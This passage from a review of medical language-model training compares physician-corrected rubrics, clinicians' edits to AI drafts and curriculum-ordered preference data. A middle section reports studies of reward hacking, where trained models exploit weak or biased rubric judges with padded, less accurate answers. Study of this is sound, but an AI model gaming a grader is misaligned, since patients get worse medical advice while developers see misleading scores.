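| Training criteria | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench overall | Reasoning | Safety and ethics |
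|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts corrected by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Generated from principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Generated from principles, more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

On HealthBench Hard, the drafts raised the score by 16.0 points and the physicians' corrections added another 1.7. The corrections made a larger difference on the full test, adding 4.1 points to the drafts' 6.3. They also accounted for the entire 6.9-point rise in reasoning, but the safety and ethics score was 3.6 points lower with the corrections than with the drafts alone. This drop doesn't support Lyu and colleagues' claim that the physicians' input made safety-critical behaviour more consistent.

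Chance could explain several of the score differences between the draft and corrected criteria. Lyu and colleagues report no repeated training runs and no error bars. Some of the test sets also appear to be small, so the 3.6-point drop in safety and the 6.9-point rise in reasoning could each easily be random. All seven safety scores for their models and the two original models fit a test of 109 questions, which would make the drop four questions. Most of the reasoning scores fit a test of 102 questions, which would make the rise seven questions.

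The researchers write that the reasoning scores changed little and that training mainly improved helpfulness and safety. This is a sensible reading of the results as a whole, since the drafts didn't raise the reasoning score and the version with the most training questions scored lower than the one with physicians' corrections.

Longer answers could also explain the gain on HealthBench Hard. Lyu and colleagues don't report answer length, and their scores don't appear to be adjusted for it. OpenAI's adjustment subtracts about 8 points per 1,000 characters, so it would cancel the 1.7-point gain if the corrected criteria had made answers just over 200 characters longer.

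A change in style may also explain some of the much larger gain from the drafts. Training on the drafts raised the model's creative writing score on Arena-Hard, a general test judged by a language model, from 13.2 to 50.5. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the model became better at following instructions and organizing its answers. It may also have learned a fuller style that LLM judges score highly, and either change could have happened without the model learning any medicine.

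Comparing the drafts with the corrections doesn't measure the physicians' full contribution. GPT-5.1 had access to the physicians' preferences between answers when it wrote the drafts, so the model trained on the drafts also benefited from their judgement. Measuring the full contribution would require another set of drafts written without those preferences.

The principles worked about as well as the corrections they came from, scoring slightly higher on both HealthBench measures and lower on reasoning. This suggests that much of the useful content in the corrections was advice that applied to many questions. But the researchers didn't extract principles from the uncorrected drafts, so GPT-5.1 might have produced equally good ones without the physicians' edits.

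Applying the principles to more questions raised the HealthBench Hard score by another 2.8 points, more than correcting the original drafts had. In a separate experiment with fixed compute, training on more questions also worked better than repeating a smaller set. A developer with a limited budget would probably gain more on this benchmark by applying good general criteria widely than by paying physicians to correct every rubric.

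However, a benchmark average is a poor measure of the most important corrections. Correcting the interval for the warfarin patient's blood test would barely change a score averaged over thousands of questions. Lyu and colleagues could identify the corrections that removed a serious danger and test the models on the corresponding questions.

### How much expert labour is needed?

Two other projects tried to get more criteria from less expert work. *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) needed rubrics for about 50,000 questions. Gemini 3 Pro drafted them, and medical professionals corrected 500 in each cycle. The corrected rubrics then served as examples in the prompt for the next cycle. The drafts eventually passed strict expert review 96.4% of the time.

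In Health-SCORE, Yang and colleagues instead started with criteria that HealthBench's physicians had already written for health data tasks. Software grouped similar criteria, and two experts spent several weeks refining the groups into 29 reusable criteria. One requires that an answer not invent clinical information that the user didn't report. The two experts checked 500 assignments of criteria to groups and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.9. Their work took far less time than the 11 months physicians had spent on HealthBench, but it depended on what those physicians had written.

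The table compares the expert work in each project with the closest available measure of what it added to automatically written criteria.

| Project | Expert work | Result | Gain over automatic criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinAlign | 111 physicians, 632 hours | Rubrics for 7,034 questions, then 119 principles | 1.7 points on HealthBench Hard, 4.1 overall |
| ProMedical | Corrections in batches of 500 | Rubrics for about 50,000 questions | 1.1 to 2.9 points in choosing the better answer |
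| Health-SCORE | Two experts, several weeks | 29 reusable criteria | 2.4 points on health data tasks |

These gains are similar in size, but only ClinAlign compares drafts with corrected versions of the same drafts. Geng and colleagues compared ProMedical with two earlier methods of generating rubrics automatically. They relabeled the same preference data with each method and trained Qwen3-8B on the labels. The model scored 81.9 with ProMedical's labels, against 79.0 and 80.9 with the others. But ProMedical also organizes its criteria differently, so the difference may not be due to the experts.

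Geng and colleagues report a much larger improvement in their abstract, but their figures seem to measure how much better the reward model became at judging answers, not how much the trained model's own answers improved. They write that GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy by 22.3% and its safety compliance by 21.7%. Their test of how well models judge answers found almost the same differences. The original Qwen3-8B ranked answers correctly 64.30% of the time and the trained reward model 86.55%, a difference of 22.25 points. On safety criteria, the difference was 21.75 points.

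For Health-SCORE, Yang and colleagues compared their reusable criteria with ones that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question. Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 with the reusable criteria and 0.321 with GPT-4.1's. The set of health data tasks contains only 477 conversations, and the researchers used some for training, so the difference could be due to chance.

Choosing relevant criteria mattered much more. Health-SCORE has a language model rate how relevant each criterion is to the question and uses only those with high ratings. When the researchers instead applied all 29 criteria to every question, Qwen3-8B's score fell to 0.051. For example, requiring an answer to be formatted as a clinical note is useful for documentation but harmful when a patient asks about a symptom.

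Criteria can also help without training. Yang and colleagues added the relevant criteria to GPT-5's prompt, and its context-awareness score rose from 0.23 to 0.50. Mahmoud and colleagues found a larger effect when they gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the exact criteria for each medical question. The untrained model's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.75, while one of their training runs, in which the model never saw the criteria, raised it to 0.38 at most. Some of these criteria contain the required facts, so the model could copy them. Even so, the result suggests that a model can lose points because it doesn't know what its answer will be graded on, and that training on rubrics may partly correct this rather than improve its medical knowledge.

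### Higher scores and worse answers

A model can learn to satisfy the criteria, or the judge that applies them, without giving better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues studied this form of reward hacking by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions with automatically written rubrics. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored one copy's answers during training, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, scored another's. Three frontier models from different companies then checked the judges' decisions.

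The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The share of these that all three checking models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, although its training reward kept rising. The model trained with the stronger judge reached 0.316 by the end. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge to a similar degree.

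The judges mostly erred by giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, inferring a statement the answer hadn't made, or accepting something on roughly the right topic. In the warfarin example, a judge might credit "have your INR checked" even though the criterion requires a test after three to five days. The physician's correction would then be in the rubric but have no effect on training.

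The checking models can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with medical experts on about 3,200 decisions, using a score that gives equal weight to passes and fails. The three checking models scored between 79.7 and 80.9, while the stronger training judge scored 80.2 and the weaker one 76.3. The checking models agreed with the experts about as closely as the stronger judge did, so some of the errors they found may not have been real.

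A better judge doesn't help if the rubric itself is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
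|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average length of answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The longer answers contained more false statements, mainly because they contained more statements overall. When the model met more of the criteria that require content, its answers to the same question tended to be longer and include more errors, but the proportion of false statements hardly changed. This may not reassure a patient, who could act on any one of the errors.

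The design of the rubrics probably encouraged this. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than anticipating every false or irrelevant statement it might make.

No clinician took part in the comparison. The models were instructed to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it would penalize the trained model. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each version only once.

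The effect was smaller on HealthBench questions, which have physician-written criteria and give more weight to avoiding faults (22.5%). Answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and the HealthBench score rose from 0.212 to 0.308. When the frontier models judged answers without the criteria, they rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, and their overall rating fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41. A model can therefore gain nearly ten points on HealthBench even though other judges consider its answers no better. Without answer lengths or blinded ratings, the much smaller gain from ClinAlign's corrections is difficult to interpret.

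A single bias in the judge can leave a model worse than it was before training. In a controlled experiment, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench with and without a bonus for answers containing a chosen feature. The model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus, but only 36.1 when the bonus rewarded self-praise. Bonuses for certain words or for good wishes to the reader also reduced the benefit of training, to 44.4 and 43.2.

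The model exploited a bias sooner when the feature being rewarded already tended to appear in good answers. A real judge that gives higher scores to reassuring phrases could therefore cause problems early, because careful medical answers often contain them. Wang and colleagues added the biases deliberately, so their results show that this can happen but not how often it does.

### Making the score harder to exploit

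A stronger judge is the most direct remedy. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, it reduced the number of wrongly credited criteria about sevenfold, but it costs more to run and can't detect faults that the rubric doesn't mention.

Stopping earlier also helps when the judge is weak. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't require another judge. They give the model the criteria, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without the criteria. This gap shrinks as the model learns what the criteria require. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the gap was smallest within 75 steps of the point where the frontier models' scores peaked. The training reward did not signal this peak. Wang and colleagues instead built an AI agent that reads training logs and looks for the point where reward hacking begins.

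Other remedies change the reward. Geng and colleagues treat serious safety violations as a veto, with a penalty at least as large as the highest possible score. HealthBench's formula would give 0.68 to an answer that meets all the positive warfarin criteria but also tells the patient to stop the drug without medical advice. That is far more than the vague but less dangerous Draft A would get. ProMedical's formula would give the same answer zero or less. The veto works only for dangers that someone has listed, and only if some answers in the group avoid them, because GRPO compares the answers only with one another.

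Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding more criteria for likely errors, giving them more weight, and updating rubrics as the model finds new ways to exploit them, but they didn't test these ideas. Physicians may be especially useful for identifying such errors, because they know which plausible statements are dangerous. ClinAlign's drafting prompt discouraged criteria that penalize errors by asking for criteria "in positive, additive form".

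Criteria can also discourage padding directly. One of Health-SCORE's 29 criteria requires answers not to be long or repetitive. After training, answers averaged 364 tokens, compared with 683 for the original model and 425 for a model trained on HealthBench's own criteria, so padding can't explain Health-SCORE's gains. Yang and colleagues caution that a model could still exploit the criteria in other ways, such as by using stock phrases that the judge recognizes.

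None of these measures replaces an evaluation by people who haven't seen the criteria. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* reports that clinicians sometimes preferred a model with lower automatic scores. For ClinAlign, Lyu and colleagues could show physicians unlabeled answers of matched length from the models trained on the draft criteria and on the corrected criteria. The physicians could then judge whether the 632 hours of corrections had produced better medical advice.

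## Corrections collected while clinicians work

Clinicians who use a language model at work correct it as part of their job, whereas physicians who revise rubrics do so as a separate, paid task. They read the model's draft of a note or a reply to a patient, change what they don't like, and sign or send the result. Each edited draft leaves a before-and-after pair that costs the developer almost nothing. How useful these pairs are for training depends on why clinicians made the changes, and many of their reasons have little to do with mistakes by the model.

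### What doctors change in a draft

In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another could edit a draft by GPT-4o, and a third could tell GPT-4o what to change. The doctors left most drafts unchanged; they edited 34 of the 144 directly (23.6%) and gave instructions for 51.

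Clinicians' direct edits shortened the drafts from an average of 356 characters to 264. Across both ways of editing, the researchers counted 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content and 9 rewordings. Most deletions removed repetition, unnecessary detail or a closing line telling the patient to consult a doctor. Some of the corrections were important. One draft falsely told patients that no needle goes into the eye during the operation. Another told them to fast for six hours, although two hours is enough under local anaesthesia.

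Many edits adapted generic answers to India. The doctors changed dollars to rupees, replaced the name of one surgical technique with that of another more common there, and added advice to avoid sunlight and dust. They also made the tone softer and more conversational without making the advice more tentative. One doctor said a patient who asks about swimming should hear a definite "no, not for the first month".

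A model trained on these edits would probably learn to write shorter, less detailed answers. That may suit patients, but it could lower the model's score on a rubric that counts how many relevant points an answer covers. It is also unclear whether the doctors' own style is the right target. Other doctors in the study, who didn't know how each answer was produced, rated the answers written from scratch as less accurate, less complete and more likely to cause harm than those based on GPT-4o's drafts. The answers written from scratch averaged only 90 characters.

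Text that doctors leave unchanged is also hard to interpret. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left the one-week advice in a draft because it was "not completely wrong". SFT on the final answer would train the model to give the one-week advice as if he had endorsed it.

Clinicians can also edit different kinds of writing in opposite directions. Ambient AI tools record a consultation and draft the clinical note. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced passages in these drafts, they added hedging more often than they removed it, though the pattern varied between vendors and specialties. Hedging makes sense in a note because a "possible" before a diagnosis is useful to the next doctor who reads it, while a patient who asks about swimming mainly wants a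 yes or no. Edits to one kind of document may therefore be poor training data for another.

Clinicians also differ in how much they edit. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, conclude that clinicians mostly compress and reorganize ambient AI drafts. A small group changed very little, while another rewrote heavily. If a developer pools everyone's edits, most of the changes will come from the heavy rewriters, whether or not their notes are better.

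### Information the model never had

A more serious problem is that clinicians know things the model doesn't. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 US encounters from an ambient AI product, covering more than 50 specialties. They looked at the assessment and plan, the part of a note that gives the diagnosis and next steps. They estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one ungrounded edit, a change to the medical content that the model's input doesn't support. The clinician may have noticed something without saying it aloud, or spoken to a colleague after the recording ended.

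An edit that adds information missing from the model's input is often correct and improves the note, but training on it can do harm. Suppose a doctor adds "INR 7.2" to a note because the blood test came back after the consultation. SFT on that note trains the model to write an INR value when its input contains none, so the model can learn to make up values in similar notes.

The 45% figure is a rough estimate. A language model flagged 57% of the notes as containing ungrounded edits. One of the researchers then reviewed 20 random encounters by hand and judged 80% of them to be true cases. Multiplying the two percentages gives 45.6%. With only 20 reviews, sampling error alone could put the figure anywhere from about a third to a half. The calculation also leaves out ungrounded edits that the language model missed, so the true figure could be higher. The figure is a share of notes, not edits,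 and a note is included even if only one phrase is ungrounded.

### Sorting the edits

Jeong and colleagues split each before-and-after pair into atomic edits. An atomic edit is the smallest change that has a single reason behind it, so a doctor who corrects a dose and also turns a paragraph into a list has made two. The researchers then classify each atomic edit in three ways:

| Question | Categories | Example of each |
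|---|---|---|
| Does it change the medical content? | Clinical or non-clinical | Replacing "antibiotics" with "vancomycin"; turning a paragraph into a list |
| Does the model's input support it? | Grounded or ungrounded | Adding a dose from an earlier note; adding a dose the patient mentioned by phone |
| Would most clinicians make it? | Global or personal | Correcting a wrong diagnosis; writing "f/u" for "follow up" |

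The question about the model's input applies only to clinical edits. An edit that reflects a doctor's personal preference can still be clinical, because some doctors hedge more or include more background than others.

GPT-5.5 finds and labels the atomic edits. A filter then undoes the unsuitable ones by removing what the clinician added and restoring what they deleted or replaced. GPT-5.5 repairs any sentence this breaks. The Grounded filter undoes only ungrounded clinical edits. A stricter version, Grounded + Global, also undoes personal edits.

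Suppose the warfarin patient took the antibiotic, began to bleed and went into hospital. The hospital's notes record an INR of 7.2 and don't mention the patient's family. The model drafts a discharge summary and the doctor edits it:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Model's draft | Bleeding on admission. High INR. Stopped warfarin. Follow up with warfarin clinic. |
| Doctor's version | Bleeding on admission. INR 7.2. Stopped warfarin. Daughter will manage tablets. F/u with warfarin clinic. |
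| After the Grounded filter | Bleeding on admission. INR 7.2. Stopped warfarin. F/u with warfarin clinic. |
| After Grounded + Global | Bleeding on admission. INR 7.2. Stopped warfarin. Follow up with warfarin clinic. |

Both filters keep the INR value because it is in the notes and most doctors would prefer the number. Both remove the sentence about the daughter because the doctor learned it in a conversation the model had no record of. The "f/u" edit is a matter of taste, so only the stricter filter reverses it. The patient's real record keeps the doctor's full version, since the filters change only the copy used for training. Developers can still learn from the sentence about the daughter. If doctors often add this kind of detail, the software may need access to the discharge conversation, because training can't supply what was said there.

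The filter is only as good as its labels. Jeong and colleagues compared GPT-5.5's labels with those of experts, including nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training who diagnose and treat patients):

| Distinction | GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts | All the experts agreed with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | 75% | 84% |
| Grounded or ungrounded | 75% to 80% | 63% to 65% |
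| Global or personal | 52% | 64% |

When judging whether edits reflected personal style, GPT-5.5 matched the experts on 13 of 25. The researchers had chosen a nearly even mix of edits that it had labelled global and personal, so random guessing would have done about as well. They had also oversampled rarer combinations, such as non-clinical edits that most clinicians would make, so GPT-5.5 may do better on a typical set. Still, the Grounded + Global filter probably reverses many edits that are not personal.

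### Training on raw and filtered edits

Hospitals and vendors don't publish real edits to AI drafts, so Jeong and colleagues built a semi-synthetic dataset from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. Three small open models (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) used a patient's earlier notes to draft the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. GPT-5.5 then imitated a clinician's edits by revising each draft to match the summary a real clinician had written for the same stay, first in medical content and then in style. The wording of the edits therefore comes from GPT-5.5, but the details they add come from real clinicians.

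Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these edits and judged them all reasonable and coherent. They found that 21 agreed with the real clinician's summary and that the other four didn't alter the medical content.

The researchers then used SFT to train each model on the edited versions of its own drafts, with about 3,300 to 4,800 examples per model. They measured agreement with clinicians' summaries using MEDCON, which compares the medical terms in two texts and gives a score from 0 to 1. They measured groundedness in several ways, including an accuracy score from 1 to 5 and the share of a summary's claims supported by the patient's earlier notes.

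| Model | Training | MEDCON | Supported claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 0.229 | 86% | 2.32 |
| Gemma | Raw edits | 0.359 | 80% | 2.14 |
| Gemma | Grounded edits | 0.355 | 88% | 3.16 |
| Qwen | None | 0.253 | 90% | 3.39 |
| Qwen | Raw edits | 0.380 | 75% | 1.94 |
| Qwen | Grounded edits | 0.371 | 88% | 3.32 |

Training on raw edits made the summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the notes. For Llama, MEDCON rose from 0.290 to 0.363 while accuracy fell from 2.92 to 1.95. Judged by MEDCON alone, all three models improved. The Grounded filter kept more than 90% of the MEDCON gain for Gemma and Qwen and prevented most or all of the loss in groundedness.

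A further test with Qwen supports the researchers' explanation. They undid 30%, 50%, 75% and finally all of the ungrounded edits, and accuracy rose at each step, from 1.94 with none undone to 3.32. MEDCON stayed between 0.371 and 0.382, partly because the researchers had already removed unsupported statements from the reference summaries, so a model could earn little credit for inventing what a clinician happened to know.

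Groundedness also fell in all three models when the researchers trained them on summaries that clinicians had written themselves, so the problem isn't specific to edits. Any training text carries the same risk if its writer knew things that weren't in the model's input. This includes the reference notes that developers commonly use for SFT.

The filtered results look slightly worse when length is taken into account. Qwen's summaries averaged 109 words before training and 220 after training on grounded edits. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the trained model makes more than twice as many unsupported claims per summary, even though the share of claims that are unsupported rose only from 10% to 12%. A doctor checking the summary would notice the larger number of unsupported claims more than the small rise in their share.

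Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten patients without knowing which model had written them. They judged only how well the earlier notes supported each summary:

| Training | Better grounded than the untrained model | About equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw edits | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Grounded edits | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Grounded + Global edits | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The untrained model was therefore better grounded than the one trained on raw edits in 80% of cases. The experiment had only ten patients, so the exact percentages mean little, but the result for raw edits agrees with the automatic scores. The stricter filter gave mixed results, and for Qwen and Llama it also lost more of the agreement with clinicians' summaries. This would be expected if the filter was discarding useful edits along with personal ones. Nobody asked the nurse practitioners which summary they would rather use,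 so the experiment doesn't show that the filtered edits made the summaries more useful.

### How far the simulated edits resemble real ones

The simulated edits were much heavier than real ones seem to be. GPT-5.5 made Gemma's drafts nearly twice as long, from 192 words to 369 on average, and Qwen's nearly three times as long. The eye surgeons in India and the clinicians Cho and colleagues studied mostly shortened the drafts they edited. Clinicians' real edits to AI summaries changed about 6% of the tokens in an earlier study, *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023). In the same study, 46% of the tokens differed between the model's summaries and ones people had written independently.

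Jeong and colleagues created something closer to the second situation by moving each draft towards an independently written summary. Models would probably learn less from each note with real edits, both good and bad. About 28% of the simulated atomic edits to Llama's drafts were ungrounded. The share in real notes could be quite different, because the 45% estimate doesn't measure how many edits in each note were ungrounded.

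Filtering may also have been easier because GPT-5.5 both simulated the edits and labelled them. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the labelling and filtering instead, its decisions under the Grounded filter matched GPT-5.5's about 82% of the time. Qwen trained on Opus's selection scored 2.85 for accuracy, well above the 1.94 from raw edits but below the untrained model's 3.39. How much a filter helps therefore depends noticeably on which model does the labelling.

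Five of the six researchers list an affiliation with Abridge, a company that makes software for drafting clinical notes, and the sixth acknowledges its support for his lab. The two lead authors did the work as interns there. Abridge has an interest in showing that clinicians' edits can improve a model, so these ties are a stronger reason to doubt that filtering the edits helps than to doubt that raw edits make a model worse. The researchers had 30,000 real encounters from a working product but did not report training a model on them. Outsiders could not have reproduced such a test, but it would have shown whether the filter works on edits that clinicians actually made.

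Jeong and colleagues used only SFT, so their results don't show what would happen with DPO. Ungrounded additions might do even more damage with DPO, because its update falls mostly on the words that differ between the draft and the edited version. In the discharge summary example, DPO would train the model to prefer the version that mentions the daughter.

### Learning from the words that doctors delete

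SFT on an edited note ignores the words that the clinician removed. Yao and colleagues developed a method called SALT to use them. It lines up the draft with the edited version and sorts the words into those the clinician kept, added or deleted. If p is the probability that the model gives to a word, the loss is:

- −ln p for each word that the clinician kept or added
- −ln(1 − p) for each word that the clinician deleted.

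If the model gives a deleted word a probability of 0.9, the loss is 2.30, but at a probability of 0.1 it is only 0.11. Training therefore most strongly discourages rejected words that the model is still likely to write. In Draft B, SALT would lower the probability of "two weeks" for the blood test, raise that of "three to five days" and reinforce the good advice around it. Developers can give the groups of words different weights.

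The researchers, two of whom worked at Abridge, had notes from ten physicians who used the company's product. Doctors and scribes had edited the notes for their own use, without instructions from the researchers. The researchers trained T5, an early and much smaller language model, on just 70 notes from seven physicians, divided into 1,279 short passages. They scored its summaries by word overlap with the edited ones (ROUGE-1). SALT scored 58.4, compared with 57.8 for SFT on the same edits.

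That is a small gain, and after SFT on the edited notes, the model's score on the older notes it was first trained on fell from 36.1 to 34.3. When the researchers mixed some of the older notes back in, treating the human-written summaries as if they were edits of the model's own summaries, the score on the older notes recovered to 36.3 and the score on the edited ones rose to 60.4. A hospital that adapts a model to a few doctors' edits should therefore check that the model hasn't become worse at its other tasks.

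SALT also did better than DPO on the same edits. With a tiny version of GPT-2, ROUGE-1 was 0.394 for SALT, 0.381 for SFT and at most 0.379 for DPO. Yao and colleagues suggest that DPO does worse because it penalizes the whole rejected summary, even though most of its words also appear in the edited one. This can only be part of the explanation, because text before the first change cancels out in DPO's formula.

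SALT treats every edit as an improvement. If a doctor adds the sentence about the daughter, training with SALT makes the model more likely to write it, just as SFT does. Yao and colleagues measured success mainly by similarity to the edited notes, but in Jeong and colleagues' work this kind of similarity rose even as groundedness fell. The T5 results therefore can't show whether the model had begun to invent details. Yao and colleagues did warn that an edit alone doesn't reveal whether the user was fixing an error or following a personal preference, and they recommended separating the two.

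### When a language model makes the corrections

Privacy rules make real edits hard to obtain. Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *SYNFAC-EDIT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stand in for clinicians. The task was to summarize hospital notes as discharge instructions for patients. The researchers created preference pairs in two ways. In one, GPT inserted errors into a good human-written summary, and the version with errors became the rejected answer. In the other, GPT tried to correct a weaker model's summary, and the edited version became the preferred answer.

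Inserting errors worked well. Two medical students compared 50 summaries from Llama 2 7B after different kinds of training, looking for missing or wrong information. When the rejected answers contained errors inserted by GPT-4, the students preferred SALT to SFT in 74% of comparisons and DPO to SFT in 60%. With only 50 summaries, chance could easily explain the 60% but is unlikely to explain the 74%.

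Correcting weak summaries worked much less well, even though it is closer to what clinicians do. A doctor and two medical students reviewed ten examples and preferred GPT-4's corrected version on factual grounds only 27% of the time, so by their judgement most of these pairs were mislabeled. Llama 2 did much worse than SFT when trained on such pairs, although GPT-2 still improved. Mishra and colleagues think the corrections were too simple to teach Llama 2 much, but the wrong labels could also explain the result.

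GPT-4 is old, and newer models probably correct summaries better. The difference between the two methods still makes sense, because repairing a bad summary is harder than spoiling a good one. A model can spoil a summary just by removing or distorting something, but a repair requires finding what is wrong and knowing what is right, which is the knowledge developers want from a clinician.

### Keeping personal preferences out of the model

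If a doctor always writes "f/u", software that did the same would save the doctor some work, but the model need not be trained to write that way for everyone. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that leaves the model unchanged. After each substantial edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points, brief". When a similar document comes up, the software adds the relevant descriptions to the prompt. The user can read and correct the descriptions.

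In tests on summaries and emails, users had less to change with this method than with the alternatives the researchers tried. However, GPT-4 simulated the users and edited according to fixed style preferences. Real clinicians edit for both style and facts. If a doctor often adds who will manage a patient's tablets, the software might record this as a preference and prompt the model to include it in every summary, even when the patient's notes don't include this information. Descriptions of personal preferences would therefore need the same check for groundedness as training examples.

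For edits that belong in training, developers must choose between training the model to imitate the edited text and training it on before-and-after pairs. In experiments by Misra and colleagues, the better choice depended on the task and on whether simulated users fixed all the problems or only some. Because developers rarely know in advance how thorough their users will be, the researchers also trained one model with SFT, one with DPO and one with both losses, then had an algorithm choose among them during use based on how much users changed each model's drafts.

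Across the four combinations of task and user, this approach was never more than 0.08 behind the best method in average edit distance. SFT was up to 0.57 behind and DPO up to 0.87. Training on the combined loss alone was up to 0.15 behind, so most of the reduction in the worst-case gap came from using both kinds of feedback.

Misra and colleagues assume that users edit a draft based on context that the model also receives. An ungrounded edit breaks this assumption because the doctor is responding to something outside the model's input, and neither SFT nor DPO corrects for this.

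Choosing a model by how little people edit its drafts is also risky in medicine, because clinicians may leave a draft unedited when they have overlooked a mistake. The surgeon who let the one-week advice stand would have counted as a satisfied user. A hospital using this approach would need clinicians to review a sample of unedited drafts too, so that the algorithm didn't favour the model whose mistakes are easiest to overlook.

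## Experiments on the order of training examples

Developers can train a model on pairs, rubrics or edits in any order. The best way to test whether order matters in medicine would be to train two copies of a model with preference alignment on the same clinicians' corrections, one from easy to hard and the other in shuffled order. A brief search of preprints, PubMed and the web found no study that combines expert corrections, preference alignment and a curriculum in a medical model, though one may exist.

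Some projects come close to testing the order of training examples. *MentalHospital* (2026) describes a model that scores psychiatric consultations. When the model's score is uncertain, the candidates that match specialists' judgement become the preferred answers for DPO, and the rest become the rejected ones. This method selects hard cases but does not put them in order. In ClinAlign, Lyu and colleagues combined physicians' corrections with GRPO and found a benefit from more varied questions.

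A study that combined expert feedback, preference alignment and curriculum learning would also have to separate their effects. This would require training eight versions of one model, one for each combination of correction source (clinicians or a language model), training method (DPO or SFT) and example order (curriculum or shuffled). Most of the existing experiments vary only the order.

### Staged training is not a tested curriculum

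Many developers train a model in stages and call this a curriculum. Suppose a developer trains a model for a week on pairs like Drafts A and B of the warfarin answer, where one is clearly better. In the second week, the pairs differ only in the timing of the blood test, and the model's answers improve. The easy pairs may have prepared the model for the hard ones, but the improvement could also have come from the additional training or the new information in the hard pairs. The model might have done just as well with all the pairs mixed together. To find out, the developer has to train a second copy on the same pairs in random order, for the same number of steps.

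Ideally, the second copy, which serves as the control, is also trained in stages, but with randomly chosen examples in each. Some developers update the reference model between stages, for example, which could help or harm the model being trained whatever the order of the pairs.

### Preference pairs outside medicine

Pattnaik and colleagues introduced Curri-DPO, an early method for ordering preference pairs, in 2024. As *STAGE* (2026) describes it, Curri-DPO makes several pairs from a ranked set of answers to each question, then trains on pairs with large reward gaps before those with small ones. *STAGE* orders pairs by model size instead of reward. The preferred answer always comes from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, while the rejected answer comes from a model with 0.6 billion parameters in the first stage, 8 billion in the second and 30 billion in the third. This method needs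 no reward scores, but it assumes that the largest model always gives the best answer. When both models answer a medical question correctly, the pair mainly teaches the model being trained to write like the largest model.

Li and colleagues ran the most careful test of order, sorting pairs on a grid of question complexity and score gap. They trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, the set of AI-rated answers, and included a version with the same stages but randomly assigned pairs. Language models graded the results on two general tests, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard.

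| Training | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Arena-Hard (win rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 8.15 | 35.2% |
| Same stages, random pairs | 8.08 | 34.5% |
| Pairs weighted by score gap, not ordered | 8.20 | 36.5% |
| Ordered by question complexity | 8.12 | 35.9% |
| Ordered by score gap | 8.28 | 38.5% |
| Ordered by both (best fixed path) | 8.48 | 41.2% |
| Ordered by both (self-paced) | 8.52 | 41.8% |

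Ordering by score gap raised the MT-Bench score by 0.20 compared with random stages, and the best fixed path through the grid raised it by 0.40. Each score is an average of five training runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.07 between runs, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Results were similar for Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers trained on pairs ranked by people. It scored 7.60 with random stages, 7.82 with score-gap order and 8.05 with the self-paced schedule.

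Three annotators also compared answers to 300 questions without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the best fixed path to ordinary DPO 58.3% of the time and ordinary DPO 27.0% of the time; the rest were ties. This is reassuring because GPT-4 had both rated the answers in UltraFeedback and graded the automatic tests. The annotators did not compare the best fixed path with the version that had random stages, but the automatic scores suggest that stages alone bring no benefit.

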